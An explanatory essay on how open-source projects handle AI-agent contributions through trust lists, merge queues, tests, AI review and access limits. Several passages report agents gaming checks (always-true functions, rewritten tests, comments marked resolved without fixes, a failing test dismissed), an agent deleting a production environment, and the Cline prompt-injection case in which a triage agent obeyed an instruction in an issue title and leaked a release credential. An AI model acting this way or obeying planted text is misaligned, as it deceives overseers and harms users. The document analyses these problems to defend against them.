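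To add someone, a maintainer writes "vouch" in a comment on the issue that person opened, and Vouch updates the file. Rudra (2026), in *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, quotes Hashimoto's advice that newcomers should simply introduce themselves and say what they would like to do. Only people with write access can vouch, so a newcomer who gets in can't vouch for others. Being vouched for lets a person submit changes for review, but a reviewer still has to accept each change before it is merged.

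An agent could write a friendly introduction in seconds, so requiring one is a low barrier. It mostly stops people who send the same agent to dozens of projects and never read the replies. The denouncements probably matter more, because they let maintainers refuse somebody once instead of 14 times.

### Why an imported list can admit the wrong person

Projects can also set Vouch to read each other's lists. Hashimoto hopes that projects with shared values will form a web of trust, in which a vouch or denouncement in one project affects the others.

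Suppose the calendar project's maintainers import the list of vouched contributors from a text editor whose maintainers they respect. The editor's maintainers have vouched for Dana Marsh, who writes excellent translations of its menus. Marsh now sends the calendar project a 2,000-line change to the way it stores dates, which an agent wrote and Marsh can't explain. The calendar's maintainers take work only from people who can explain their code, so they would never have vouched for Marsh. But Vouch lets the pull request through because Marsh is on the editor's list.

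The editor's maintainers were sensible people, as the calendar's maintainers believed, and they were right about Marsh's translations. The computer scientist Bruce Christianson gives a similar example in *Living in an Impossible World* (2013). Bob is delighted with Carol's garage and honestly recommends it to Alice, but Alice gets worse service because Carol fancies Bob and had been making a special effort for him.

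Trust is not transitive. If A trusts B and B trusts C, it doesn't follow that A should trust C. One reason, which the LWN commenter neilbrown (2025) points out in *Six degrees of separation*, is that trust covers only particular tasks, so little of it can pass along a chain. Another is that doing a job well and judging who else can do it are different skills. Researchers who model trust networks call confidence in the first skill functional trust and confidence in the second referral trust. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) defines a chain as valid only if its last link is functional trust and every earlier link is referral trust. The calendar's maintainers would need to trust the editor's maintainers to judge people who write date-handling code, but they have no evidence of how well the editor's maintainers do that.

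The same paper gives a rule, from a system called subjective logic, for how much trust should shrink along a chain. An opinion has three parts that add up to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. If *x* is A's opinion of B's recommendations and *y* is B's opinion of C, then A's opinion of C should be

$$x \otimes y = (x_b y_b,\; x_b y_d,\; x_d + x_u + x_b y_u).$$

Suppose the calendar project's opinion of the editor's recommendations is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the editor's opinion of Marsh is (0.9, 0, 0.1). The calendar project's belief in Marsh should then be 0.72, and its uncertainty 0.28. If the recommendation came through one more equally trusted project, belief would fall to about 0.58. A Vouch list doesn't attach such numbers to names, so a name counts in full however many projects have passed it on. The formula alone would still not have kept Marsh out, because the editor's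 0.9 was an opinion about translations.

Importing a list also means accepting other people's future decisions. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, warned about arrangements in which B can add to the things A trusts without A's consent or even knowledge. The editor's maintainers could vouch for ten more people tonight. They could also denounce somebody after a personal quarrel, and the calendar project would lose a good contributor without hearing the other side.

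One developer has built an index that collects Vouch files from across GitHub and gives each user a single score, with vouches from popular projects counting for more. In *Show HN*, rosslazer proposes letting projects use this data to approve contributors automatically. Maintainers would then lose what little they could still learn from seeing which project vouched for whom. Tangled, a code-hosting site, takes a more useful approach. When a maintainer vouches for someone after a pull request, Tangled attaches that pull request to the vouch as evidence (oppi.li, 2026). A calendar maintainer could then see that Marsh's vouch came from a menu translation and judge how much to rely on it.

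### Projects that stopped taking outside code

Some maintainers have concluded that they don't need outsiders' code at all. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Steve Ruiz (2026) explains why tldraw, which makes drawing software, decided to automatically close all pull requests from outsiders. Ruiz uses AI to write code and expects the rest of the team to do the same. He asks, "If writing the code is the easy part ..."

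Ruiz had a script that used Claude to turn hurried notes into tidy bug reports. Some of the reports described bugs that didn't exist, and outsiders pointed their own agents at them and sent in fixes. In the past nobody would have put much work into such a poor report. The process lacked a person who knew enough to see that the report made no sense, and outsiders couldn't easily be that person. Ruiz still wants outsiders to report problems and discuss designs.

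The web browser Ladybird ended public pull requests in June 2026. Ladybird's Andreas Kling, whom Willison quotes, justified this on the grounds of personal responsibility, arguing that the people who introduce changes must also decide that the changes belong and answer for the consequences. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) also lists OpenAI's Codex among the projects that ended or restricted public pull requests. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that Flue, a framework for building agents, turns each outside pull request into an issue or a discussion. Flue's maintainers have their own agents do most of the coding.

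*My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Andrew Lamb, 2026) describes a less drastic approach. Lamb helps maintain several widely used data-processing projects, including Apache DataFusion, where some people have sent more than ten pull requests in a day. He will now prioritize pull requests from people who use the software, past contributors, people whose work another contributor has approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. Users come first because they know which changes would help, can judge what their agent produced, and have a reason to keep working on a change until it's right.

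Lamb used to put newcomers first, for much the same reasons as Cro. He stopped because so many new patches arrived that longtime contributors waited weeks for a review. Both see review as an investment in people, but they disagree about which people to invest in. Lamb also thinks that newcomers now learn more from AI tools than from an overworked maintainer. If he is right, the case for coaching them is weaker.

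### Accepting the knowledge without the code

An outsider's rejected patch may still contain information the project needs, such as proof that a bug is real or a list of fixes that don't work. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, propose a way to keep this information without the code.

In the calendar example, the user would first fix the leap-day bug on their own computer with their own agent. A second agent would condense the session log, the diff and the test results into a "knowledge package" that states the problem, the evidence, the constraints and the approaches that failed. A third would turn the package into a format reviewers prefer, perhaps a test plan or a short memo. The user would check it all and take responsibility for its claims. The maintainers would then decide whether they wanted the change. If they did, an agent that the project controls would write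 new code for it, which would go through ordinary review and testing.

Zhang and Sun acknowledge that this method is far too much work for small fixes such as the leap-day bug. They recommend it for large changes where reviewers would otherwise have to work out the author's intentions from the code. They also recognize that contributors may dislike doing extra work only to have their code thrown away, so they suggest that projects credit the package's author separately from the person or AI agent that wrote the final version.

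The evidence so far is slight. Zhang and Sun made packages from seven small pull requests that projects had already merged, and scored the results themselves. Six of the seven packages contained enough information to reimplement the change, while none of the ordinary summaries did. When the agents couldn't see the original diff, the number fell to five, and no package had claims that could be traced to evidence. The outsider's code was therefore still useful as something to learn from. The packages were worst at capturing what a particular project would not want, which is what maintainers most need to judge. No maintainers took part, and Zhang and Sun don't claim that the method has saved anyone time.

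### Newcomers shut out

The obvious objection is that every contributor is a stranger when they submit their first patch. The note-taking app Joplin now closes newcomers' pull requests without review, according to Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*. One of the first replies came from someone who had contributed for a year and wasn't sure whether the pause applied to them. Lamb admits that his plan creates a "chicken-and-egg problem", but is confident that motivated people will find a way.

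Some newcomers will give up. Ruiz's own first attempt to add arrowheads to Excalidraw, another drawing program, ended when its maintainers closed the pull request and told him to open an issue first. He stayed, discussed the design through several rounds, and got the arrowheads accepted. But nobody hears from the people who give up, and maintainers won't notice the loss until they retire and need replacements.

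Godot starts newcomers on small jobs. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs permission before sending a new feature or a major reorganization of the code, but can fix bugs and improve the documentation. For a project that needs successors, this seems better than turning all newcomers away, though it takes more work because somebody has to review the small jobs. Ruiz's team, which has paid staff and their agents to write the code, needs successors from outside much less than a volunteer project does.

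### Manufactured reputations

If projects admit contributors based on their record, some people will manufacture one. In February 2026 Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun", which introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent with at least six merged pull requests on the agent project OpenClaw and offered to help. The account was no more than about two weeks old. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that it had opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories within two weeks of its creation, got several merged into important projects, and was using them to look for paid work. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports a warning from Socket, a security company where Lawson also works, that agents like this could be used to prepare supply-chain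 attacks, in which an attacker reaches victims through software they already depend on.

Socket warned about what such a record might later make possible; seeking paid work is not itself an attack. Lamb's preference for accounts more than a year old would have put Kai Gritun behind contributors with older accounts, but it would not stop an attacker who was willing to wait.

The best-known attacker who waited used the name Jia Tan. From 2021 this account sent useful patches to XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems and maintained by one tired volunteer. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer to accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer, and in early 2024 released versions with a hidden backdoor that could have given the attacker control of many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor that March after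 noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. It had reached only a few versions of Linux, most of them experimental.

By then Jia Tan would have passed nearly any test of reputation. In a security forum post, malwareminigun (2026) argues that a web of trust would not have helped, because the attacker really was the maintainer and had the right to issue releases. Someone replied that the original maintainer could have asked who vouched for the newcomer, but conceded that an attacker would then only have to fool somebody the maintainer trusted.

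Jia Tan's reputation took more than two years of skilled work to build. Agents could greatly reduce the effort required, and one person could run dozens of patient, helpful accounts at once. The damage a false reputation can do depends on what a project allows trusted contributors to do. Under Vouch, they can get their code into the review queue, but a reviewer still reads it. At XZ, Jia Tan could publish releases that almost nobody else examined. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) sensibly concludes that reputation still matters but can't replace evidence about the particular change.

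## The view that automated checks should decide, whoever wrote the change

A test gives the same result whether a veteran, a stranger or an agent wrote the code. People who hold this view conclude that projects should put less effort into judging contributors and more into building checks good enough to judge their changes.

### Is understanding only a sign of correctness?

Zig, Ghostty and the Linux kernel all want contributors to understand their code, but the software company madewithlove argues on its blog that this mistakes a proxy for the real aim, which is code that works. Tests measure correctness more directly. By this argument, a developer who understands every line but tests nothing is more dangerous than one who barely knows the language but tests thoroughly.

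Projects also depend on a lot of code that nobody working on them has read. The calendar program probably uses a time zone library, and the program's maintainers rely on it because it works. The parallel isn't exact, as madewithlove admits, since a stranger's patch lacks the years of use that a popular library has had.

But somebody has to repair the code later. AAIF's *Code is cheap proof is the bottleneck* reports that the engineer Austin Brown calls this problem "comprehension debt". An engineer can now ship in two hours what once took two days, and may not understand it well enough to debug it at 2 a.m. The reply from madewithlove is that the typical outside contributor sends one patch and disappears, so only the maintainers ever needed to understand it. This is fair for outsiders' patches, but it doesn't help a project whose maintainers also leave the writing to agents, because then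 there may be nobody who understands the code.

Tests alone have never made software reliable, either. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, the computer scientist Hoare (1996) attributed that reliability to design inspection and review, a wide range of targeted tests, and the steady removal of errors from products already in use.

### Two good changes that fail together

A project that lets tests decide still has to choose which version of the code to test. In *Not Rocket Science Rule*, graydon2 (2014), a former technical lead of the Rust language, complained that most projects tested and accepted code in the wrong order. Some accepted code and then tested it. Others tested each change alone and then combined the changes, with no guarantee that the combination worked.

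Suppose the calendar program has a function, `days_in_month()`, that numbers the months from 1 to 12. Ana Ruiz changes it to number them from 0 to 11, to match another library, and updates every existing use. Meanwhile, Wei Lin adds a new file with a quarterly report that sums the lengths of months 1, 2 and 3. Lin includes a test that the first quarter of 2028 has 91 days.

| Code under test | First quarter of 2028 in Lin's report | Tests |
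|---|---|---|
| Shared version + Ruiz | No report yet | Pass |
| Shared version + Lin | 31 + 29 + 31 = 91 | Pass |
| Shared version + Ruiz + Lin | 29 + 31 + 30 = 90 | Fail |

Once both changes are merged, months 1 to 3 mean February to April. Ruiz and Lin edited different files, so the version-control software reports no conflict.

A merge queue catches this by testing each change together with everything ahead of it. Following the procedure in GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, it would go like this:

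1. Ruiz's pull request passes its own checks, and a maintainer adds it to the queue. The queue creates a temporary branch containing the latest shared version plus Ruiz's change, and starts the tests.
2. A maintainer adds Lin's pull request. The queue creates a second temporary branch, with the shared version, Ruiz's change and Lin's change, and tests that too without waiting for the first result.
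3. The first branch passes, so the queue merges Ruiz's change.
4. The second branch fails, because the report gives 90 days. The queue removes Lin's pull request and shows the reason on its page.

Lin renumbers the months and tries again. If Ruiz's change had failed instead, the queue would have removed it and rebuilt Lin's branch without it. If Lin had not written the 91-day test, both changes would have merged and the report would have been wrong.

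Queues get slow when many changes arrive. The trading firm Jane Street found that if one test run takes *m* minutes, testing *n* changes in sequence takes at least *m* × *n* minutes. Jane Street's *Making never break the build scale* describes full builds that took two hours or more and changes that sometimes needed 24 hours to get through. At two hours per build, the 20 pull requests that Kyverno received within 15 minutes would take 40 hours to test in sequence.

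One remedy is to test a batch of changes together and merge them all if they pass. This works well only when few changes fail. If each change has a 5% chance of failing, a batch of ten passes about 60% of the time. At 20%, it passes about 11% of the time. After each failure, the project has to find out which change caused it, so a project that receives a lot of careless work loses much of the benefit of batching.

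The queue can also fail. On 23 April 2026, a fault in GitHub's merge queue undid changes that had already been merged, affecting only projects that used the queue as a safeguard. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories, while its chief operating officer put the number at 2,804 pull requests, according to The Stack's *GitHub bug messed up customer code COO plays down incident*. The cause was code for an unreleased feature that engineers had only partly switched off. The fault lasted just over four and a half hours, according to a status report from GitHub (2026).

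### How Vercel's agents handle an issue

Maintainers can also automate much of the work that comes before the merge. Vercel, a web-hosting company, maintains the AI SDK, a toolkit for connecting applications to AI models. By late June 2026, the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes the pipeline of agents that the team built in response.

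When a bug report arrives, one agent classifies it, a second tries to reproduce the bug by running code, a third writes a fix, and a fourth reviews the fix. A person on the team then reads the evidence and decides whether to merge.

Feature requests take a similar route. In July, a user asked for a way to block certain websites from an AI model's web searches. One agent labeled the request as a feature. A second confirmed that the option didn't exist by writing a small program that tried to use it and failed, then wrote a specification. A third implemented the option and ran a real search with Wikipedia blocked to check that the site was unreachable. A review agent rated the risk of side effects as low. Lars Grammel read all of this, along with the code, and merged the change. The pipeline then adapted the change for two older versions of the toolkit, and Grammel merged those versions too.

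After four weeks, the agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests the team merged each week. In July they accounted for over 75% of the issues closed, and open issues fell from 1,022 to 844 by early August. But an issue can close without a lasting fix, and Grammel and Dodds don't report how often the agents' fixes failed later.

In a video that MacManus quotes, Grammel said the team develops trust in a "particular agent configuration" after it has fixed many bugs of one kind. Such a record is more informative than an outside developer's account history, because Vercel's maintainers know which prompts produced each result. They would still have to rebuild part of that record whenever they changed the model.

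The web framework Astro has a similar pipeline, in which agents reproduce a bug, find its cause and check whether the behavior was intended. Its creator told MacManus that the person who reported the bug tries the proposed fix before a maintainer looks at it. This is a useful extra check because that person knows what went wrong and didn't write the fix.

### The gates at AutoGPT

Vercel's maintainers mostly run their own agents. AutoGPT, an open-source platform for building agents, lets outsiders submit work from their agents, but the work must pass several checks. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, AutoGPT engineer Nicholas Tindle describes the attraction of outside submissions as "somebody else paying for your compute".

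- AutoGPT tells agents that it will close any pull request that doesn't follow its template. Agents started to comply before the maintainers had switched on the automatic closing.
- The template asks for a test plan, in words that prompt an agent to load a set of instructions for starting the application and trying out the change.
- Changes to the backend need 80% coverage, meaning that tests must run at least 80% of the code. An agent that finds its pull request blocked will usually go and write the missing tests.
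- Contributors must sign a license agreement in a web browser, which agents are bad at. After a week without a signature, the project closes the pull request.
- An agent may not mark a reviewer's comment as resolved until it has linked to the commit that fixes the problem. Some agents had been marking every comment as resolved without touching the code.

The license agreement brings a person back into the process, so even this project doesn't rely only on checks of the code. Tindle reports that AutoGPT now almost never receives pull requests that don't work, but it does get working ones that don't fit the project's plans.

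People still decide what belongs in the project, because tests can't detect that a feature is a bad idea. Tindle also points out that whoever merges a change has to maintain it forever, so maintainers can reasonably turn down working code. At Vercel, people decide how closely to read each change, from a glance at a documentation fix to a deep review of a new public interface. People also have to choose the checks, including that 80% figure.

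### Tests that pass with or without the fix

A test is evidence for a fix only if it would have failed without the fix. A test that January has 31 days passes before and after a calendar's leap-day bug is fixed, so it can't show whether the fix works. *Active-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for bugs, requires each new test to fail on the old code and pass on the new code, and it doesn't count tests that merely assert whatever the patched code outputs.

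In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) checked how often agents' tests meet a standard like this. They identified 1,262 pull requests, opened by October 2025, in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. From the merged ones that changed a test, they chose 30 that they could rebuild and ran the old and new code 12 times each at three workload sizes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse.

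Maintainers could not have used the tests that came with these fixes to tell which were which. For 28 of the 30 fixes, the tests could run on the old code, and for 17 of those 28, every test passed. Only two of the 30 had tests that failed on the old code for a performance-related reason. In one pull request from the wider dataset, an agent's test allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that the old code did in about 0.04 milliseconds, so it would have caught only a slowdown of more than 2,000 times.

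This is a hard case for the view, but not a typical one. Slow code still gives right answers, so ordinary tests are poorly suited to catching it. A test that passes both before and after a speedup is still useful, because it can show that the speedup broke nothing. Tests probably work better for bug fixes. The 30 fixes were also not a random sample.

Tests often miss much of the code that agents change. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) found in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* that about half of the agents' pull requests that changed a program's code included no test changes. In the merged pull requests they could run, the projects' existing tests covered 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and only 27.0% in Python. When agents changed tests, coverage of their own code rose in 36% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python ones, though some of the Java code already had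 full coverage. Coverage was worst for error-handling code, where tests missed over 80% of it in both languages.

People don't seem to test their changes much better than agents do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged Java pull requests with and without signs of an agent's involvement. Within the same project and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times higher when an agent took part. The researchers detected no difference in how well tests covered the changed program code. Agents added tests more often than people did, but modified and deleted them less. That could leave projects with old tests that still pass but no longer check anything useful.

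So the problem is mostly that people treat passing tests as proof, whoever wrote them. An easy remedy is to run each new test on the old code and ask for an explanation if the test passes. A better one, supported by good evidence, is to have someone other than the author write more tests. Qi and colleagues generated their own tests for the 30 merged fixes and found that 14 changed the software's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of those, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs it was supposed to handle. One fix made a search faster but left it unable to find certain entries, depending on the order in which a user had added them.

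### Reviewers that share the author's blind spots

Many projects add an AI reviewer to catch mistakes that the tests miss. If the same model wrote the code, it may overlook its own mistakes when reviewing. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in ten of every 100 changes. A reviewer that overlooks one mistake in five would approve two of those ten changes. But if the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent and overlooks four in five of the mistakes that model tends to make, it would approve eight.

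Some maintainers therefore have a different company's model review the code or, like de Icaza, use review tools from two companies. Vercel's *eve software factory* describes a template the company offers to other teams, in which the reviewer comes from a different vendor than the agent that wrote the code. The reviewer can send the work back for up to two rounds of revision.

This is sensible and probably costs little, but it shows only that people worry about shared blind spots, not how common they are or how much a second vendor helps. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public code, so their mistakes may overlap too.

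### When a review makes correct code worse

An AI reviewer can also do harm when another agent acts on its comments. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent wrote a fix, a second reviewed it, and a third revised the code in response. The agents did not share a conversation. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the fixes and revisions. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that scores fixes to real software with hidden tests.

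On average, review made no statistically significant difference to the scores. In more than 70% of trials the score didn't change, although some of the revisions in those trials improved the code in ways the tests didn't measure.

Imbue's researchers then took 15 patches that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues with eight, six of them because the patch had no tests of its own. After the third agent addressed the comments, one of the eight patches was broken. In a case Imbue describes in detail, the more capable model, Opus, had correctly fixed how a web browser read colors, and the reviewer asked for tests. The weaker model, Sonnet, added them but also rewrote the rounding. An existing test then failed, and Sonnet dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes.

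Longer comments made this worse. Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when it saw the reviewer's full reasoning, and 19 when it saw only a summary. Opus changed nearly the same number in both cases, 11 and nine. In one task, the full comments led Sonnet to restructure eight files, and the number of passing tests dropped from 16 of 17 to eight.

One broken patch in 15 is too little data to estimate a rate, and newer models may overreach less. The color example also partly supports the case for automated checks. A test caught the mistake, which got in because an agent was allowed to decide that the failing test didn't matter. A project that blocks merging on any failure would have kept the mistake out.

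Imbue's researchers originally told the agent to fix the issues the reviewer had identified. The severe failures stopped when they told it to do so only if it was confident, or let it skip difficult issues. Another approach is to limit what the reviewer comments on. AAIF reports that Datadog, a monitoring company with nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, has a reviewer that looks only for reliability risks and must verify a concern before raising it.

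### Checks that the author can't see

A small team at StrongDM, a company that makes access-control software, has taken the view furthest. Its rules bar people from writing or reviewing the code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), the company's technology chief concedes that ordinary tests were not enough. Agents took shortcuts such as writing a function that always returned "true", and an agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to match its code.

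The team responded by writing "scenarios", which describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. Agents run the software through thousands of these scenarios an hour, using imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs. A language model then estimates what share of the runs would probably satisfy a user.

In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but works well. This approach is expensive too, since McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. McCarthy gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the scenarios work. The model that judges the results may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

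Checking against a specification has a similar appeal, because the agent that writes the code can't decide afterwards what counts as success. Vercel's template has its reviewer judge each change against criteria that another agent set in the plan. In the blocked-website example, these criteria gave Grammel something definite to check. But one success is weak evidence, and a change can meet a bad specification. Machine-checked proofs are the strictest version of this idea, and they too can only show that code meets its specification, not that the specification is right.

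HumanLayer, a company quoted by AAIF, argues that factories without people will have to wait until agents have much better ways to verify their work. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that StrongDM's approach inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does. Even madewithlove, which argues that contributors needn't understand every line, wants a person to take responsibility for each change.

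## The view that each agent's access should be limited in advance

Signatures, contributor lists and tests are meant to keep bad changes out. People who want to limit access assume that some will get in anyway, because any contributor, human or AI, will sometimes make a mistake or fall for a trick. They therefore think a project should limit how much damage an agent could do before it works out how good the agent is.

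Suppose the calendar project accepts 400 changes a year from an agent, and one in 100 is harmful. Better review might cut the harmful changes from four to two. Even two is too many if the agent can delete users' calendars, but four is only a nuisance if all it can do is spoil a branch that nobody uses yet. Limits on access also work without a good estimate of the agent's reliability, which can change with every new model. They apply even to people with excellent records, as Jia Tan had at XZ.

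### How a project limits an agent

The first step is to give each agent its own account. An agent that runs under Ana Ruiz's login can do anything Ruiz can, including deleting the repository if she owns it.

The second is least privilege, the rule that an account should have only the permissions its job requires. Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, is a fairly strict example. According to GitHub, it can push code to only one branch, takes work only from people with write access, and can't approve or merge anything. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* adds that it can't open other repositories and can access only the passwords and keys that someone has deliberately given it.

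The shared version should be a protected branch, where the required approvals and checks apply to everyone. A project can also name owners for particular files, so that a change to the encryption code needs approval from the person who knows it best. The files that contain the rules, such as the test settings and the instructions for agents, probably need an owner most. GitHub explains that Copilot's review tool reads its instructions from the branch under review so that people can try out new instructions before merging them. A person or agent submitting a bad pull request could therefore include instructions telling Copilot to review it leniently.

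Two more limits apply after the merge. The first is a staged release, in which a few users get a new version before everyone else. If the calendar has 10,000 users and a faulty version reaches 100 of them on the first day, at most 100 people get wrong totals. The second is a rollback, which returns those people to the previous version. A rollback fixes wrong totals, but it can't restore deleted data without a backup or make a leaked password secret again.

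### Can the person who assigned a task approve the result?

Many companies require two people for every change, one to write it and one to approve it. Agents create a loophole in this rule, because an employee could ask an agent for a change and then approve it herself without anyone else looking at it.

GitHub has closed the loophole for its own agent in repositories that require approvals. The person who asked for a change can't count as its approver, so someone else must approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. When an automation starts the agent, the person who set up the automation can't approve the result. But if a repository requires no approvals, Ruiz can still merge the agent's work alone.

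GitLab, a rival host, combines the identities of the agent and the person who started it. GitLab's *Composite identity* explains that the agent gets the more restrictive of their two roles. GitLab records the person as the author of the merge request (its name for a pull request), and by default authors can't approve their own. GitLab's guide for developers points out that if the agent were the author, the person could approve the work and bypass the check. GitLab reasons that, for compliance purposes, prompting an AI is "equivalent to writing the code yourself". Scheduled runs have no human user, so only the agent's own role limits what it can do. A project that uses scheduled runs should decide for itself who may approve the results.

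The approver can now be an AI too. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can let Copilot's review tool give approvals that count toward the required number. The option is off by default, and a project can restrict it to certain files. Days earlier, GitHub had extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. If a project let the review tool approve the coding agent's work, the author and approver would be formally separate, but they might well miss the same mistakes. It seems wiser to use AI approvals only for files where a mistake would do little harm.

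### Permissions for two people and two agents

Suppose Tom Berg and Ana Ruiz run the calendar project with the help of two agents. A triage agent sorts incoming bug reports, and a coding agent writes fixes. Their permissions might look like this:

| Action | Berg | Ruiz | Triage agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read reports from strangers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
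| Label reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Push code | To unprotected branches | To unprotected branches | No | To its own branch |
| Approve a change | Unless he wrote or assigned it | Unless she wrote or assigned it | No | No |
| Merge an approved change | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change the agents' instructions or permissions | With Ruiz's approval | With Berg's approval | No | No |
| Publish a release | With Ruiz's approval | With Berg's approval | No | No |

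When a user reports that the calendar drops 29 February, the triage agent labels the report as a bug. Ruiz reads the report and describes the task to the coding agent in her own words. The agent pushes a fix to its branch and opens a pull request, which Berg has to approve because Ruiz assigned the task. Berg then prepares a release, Ruiz approves it, and it goes to 100 users first.

No agent can both read strangers' messages and change the code. If the bug report contained an order to publish a new version, about the worst the triage agent could do is apply the wrong label. The separation isn't perfect, since Ruiz might paste the stranger's text into the task for the agent that changes the code. When Berg goes on holiday, Ruiz can't release anything, so a project this small needs a third person or an emergency rule.

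Turning such a table into settings also takes care. Dev Leader (2026) points out that in Copilot's command-line tool, a rule that seems to let an agent create pull requests may also let it merge and close them, because the tool checks only the first part of the command.

### Text that poses as instructions

Agents are at particular risk in shared projects because they read text that many people wrote. Bug reports, comments and documentation reach the model along with its user's request, and the model can treat text in them as instructions. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants such instructions on purpose. For example, an agent might follow a demand for the project's passwords in a bug report that a human maintainer would probably just close.

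In February 2026, an attacker used this method against Cline, an open-source coding assistant. Cline's maintainers used an AI agent to sort new issues. The attacker put an instruction in an issue's title, the agent followed it, and the attacker eventually obtained the credential for publishing new versions, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The attacker then published a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers without their consent. Users downloaded this version about 4,000 times in eight hours.

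Cline's maintainers released a corrected version, revoked the credential, and later removed the triage agent. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that the rest of the package matched the previous release. Cline was lucky, because an attacker could have used the same credential to deliver something much worse.

The triage agent only needed permission to read and label issues. Khan explains in *Clinejection* that it instead ran with broad privileges, and that the credentials for publishing Cline's nightly test versions could also publish its production releases. If the maintainers had given the agent no route to the release process, the instruction would still have fooled it, but the attacker would have gained very little.

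Attacks like this seem to be rare so far. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, a study by researchers at the security company Radware and the Technion, an Israeli university, searched 145 million items on GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI. It found 2,281 examples. Development teams' notes to their own agents made up 67% of these, and only 43 were attacks. When the researchers tried the attacks on five models, four never obeyed. The fifth, a small, fast model of the kind projects often use to sort large numbers of issues, obeyed eight.

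Better models help, but projects can't rely on them alone. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports tests in which leading coding agents still often followed planted instruction files. GitHub doesn't show its cloud agent comments from people without write access, and it strips out hidden characters. This blocks the easiest route for planting instructions, but the agent also misses useful comments from outsiders.

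### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

Amazon had two much-discussed sets of outages in which AI tools played some part, and the company disputes how the press described both.

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs failed for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It adds that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, two people normally have to sign off on Kiro's changes, but Kiro had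 its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site suffered several outages, one lasting nearly six hours. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for an engineering meeting, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times viewed two versions of the note, and that someone had deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting.

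Amazon says that only one of these incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, but it reportedly tightened its rules for about 335 critical retail systems. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes 90 days of extra approvals, documentation and automated checks for critical changes.

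The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change even if the AI wrote none of the code. But they contradict each other on the sign-off rule, and outsiders can't tell how much AI contributed to the wider "trend".

Amazon's version is more useful for the question of access. Amazon says that a role had the wrong permissions in December, and that in March its systems let one person's error have "broader impact than it should have". After the December outage, it made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Limits on access are supposed to solve both problems, which would need solving even if Amazon is right that AI was not to blame.

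### What the limits cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. By default, a project's automated workflows, including its tests, don't run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. If Copilot needs six test runs to get a fix right, and someone takes half an hour to click each time, the fix spends three hours waiting. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the click slows things down, and GitHub lets projects turn off the requirement. GitLab also lets organizations exempt chosen automated accounts from their approval rules.

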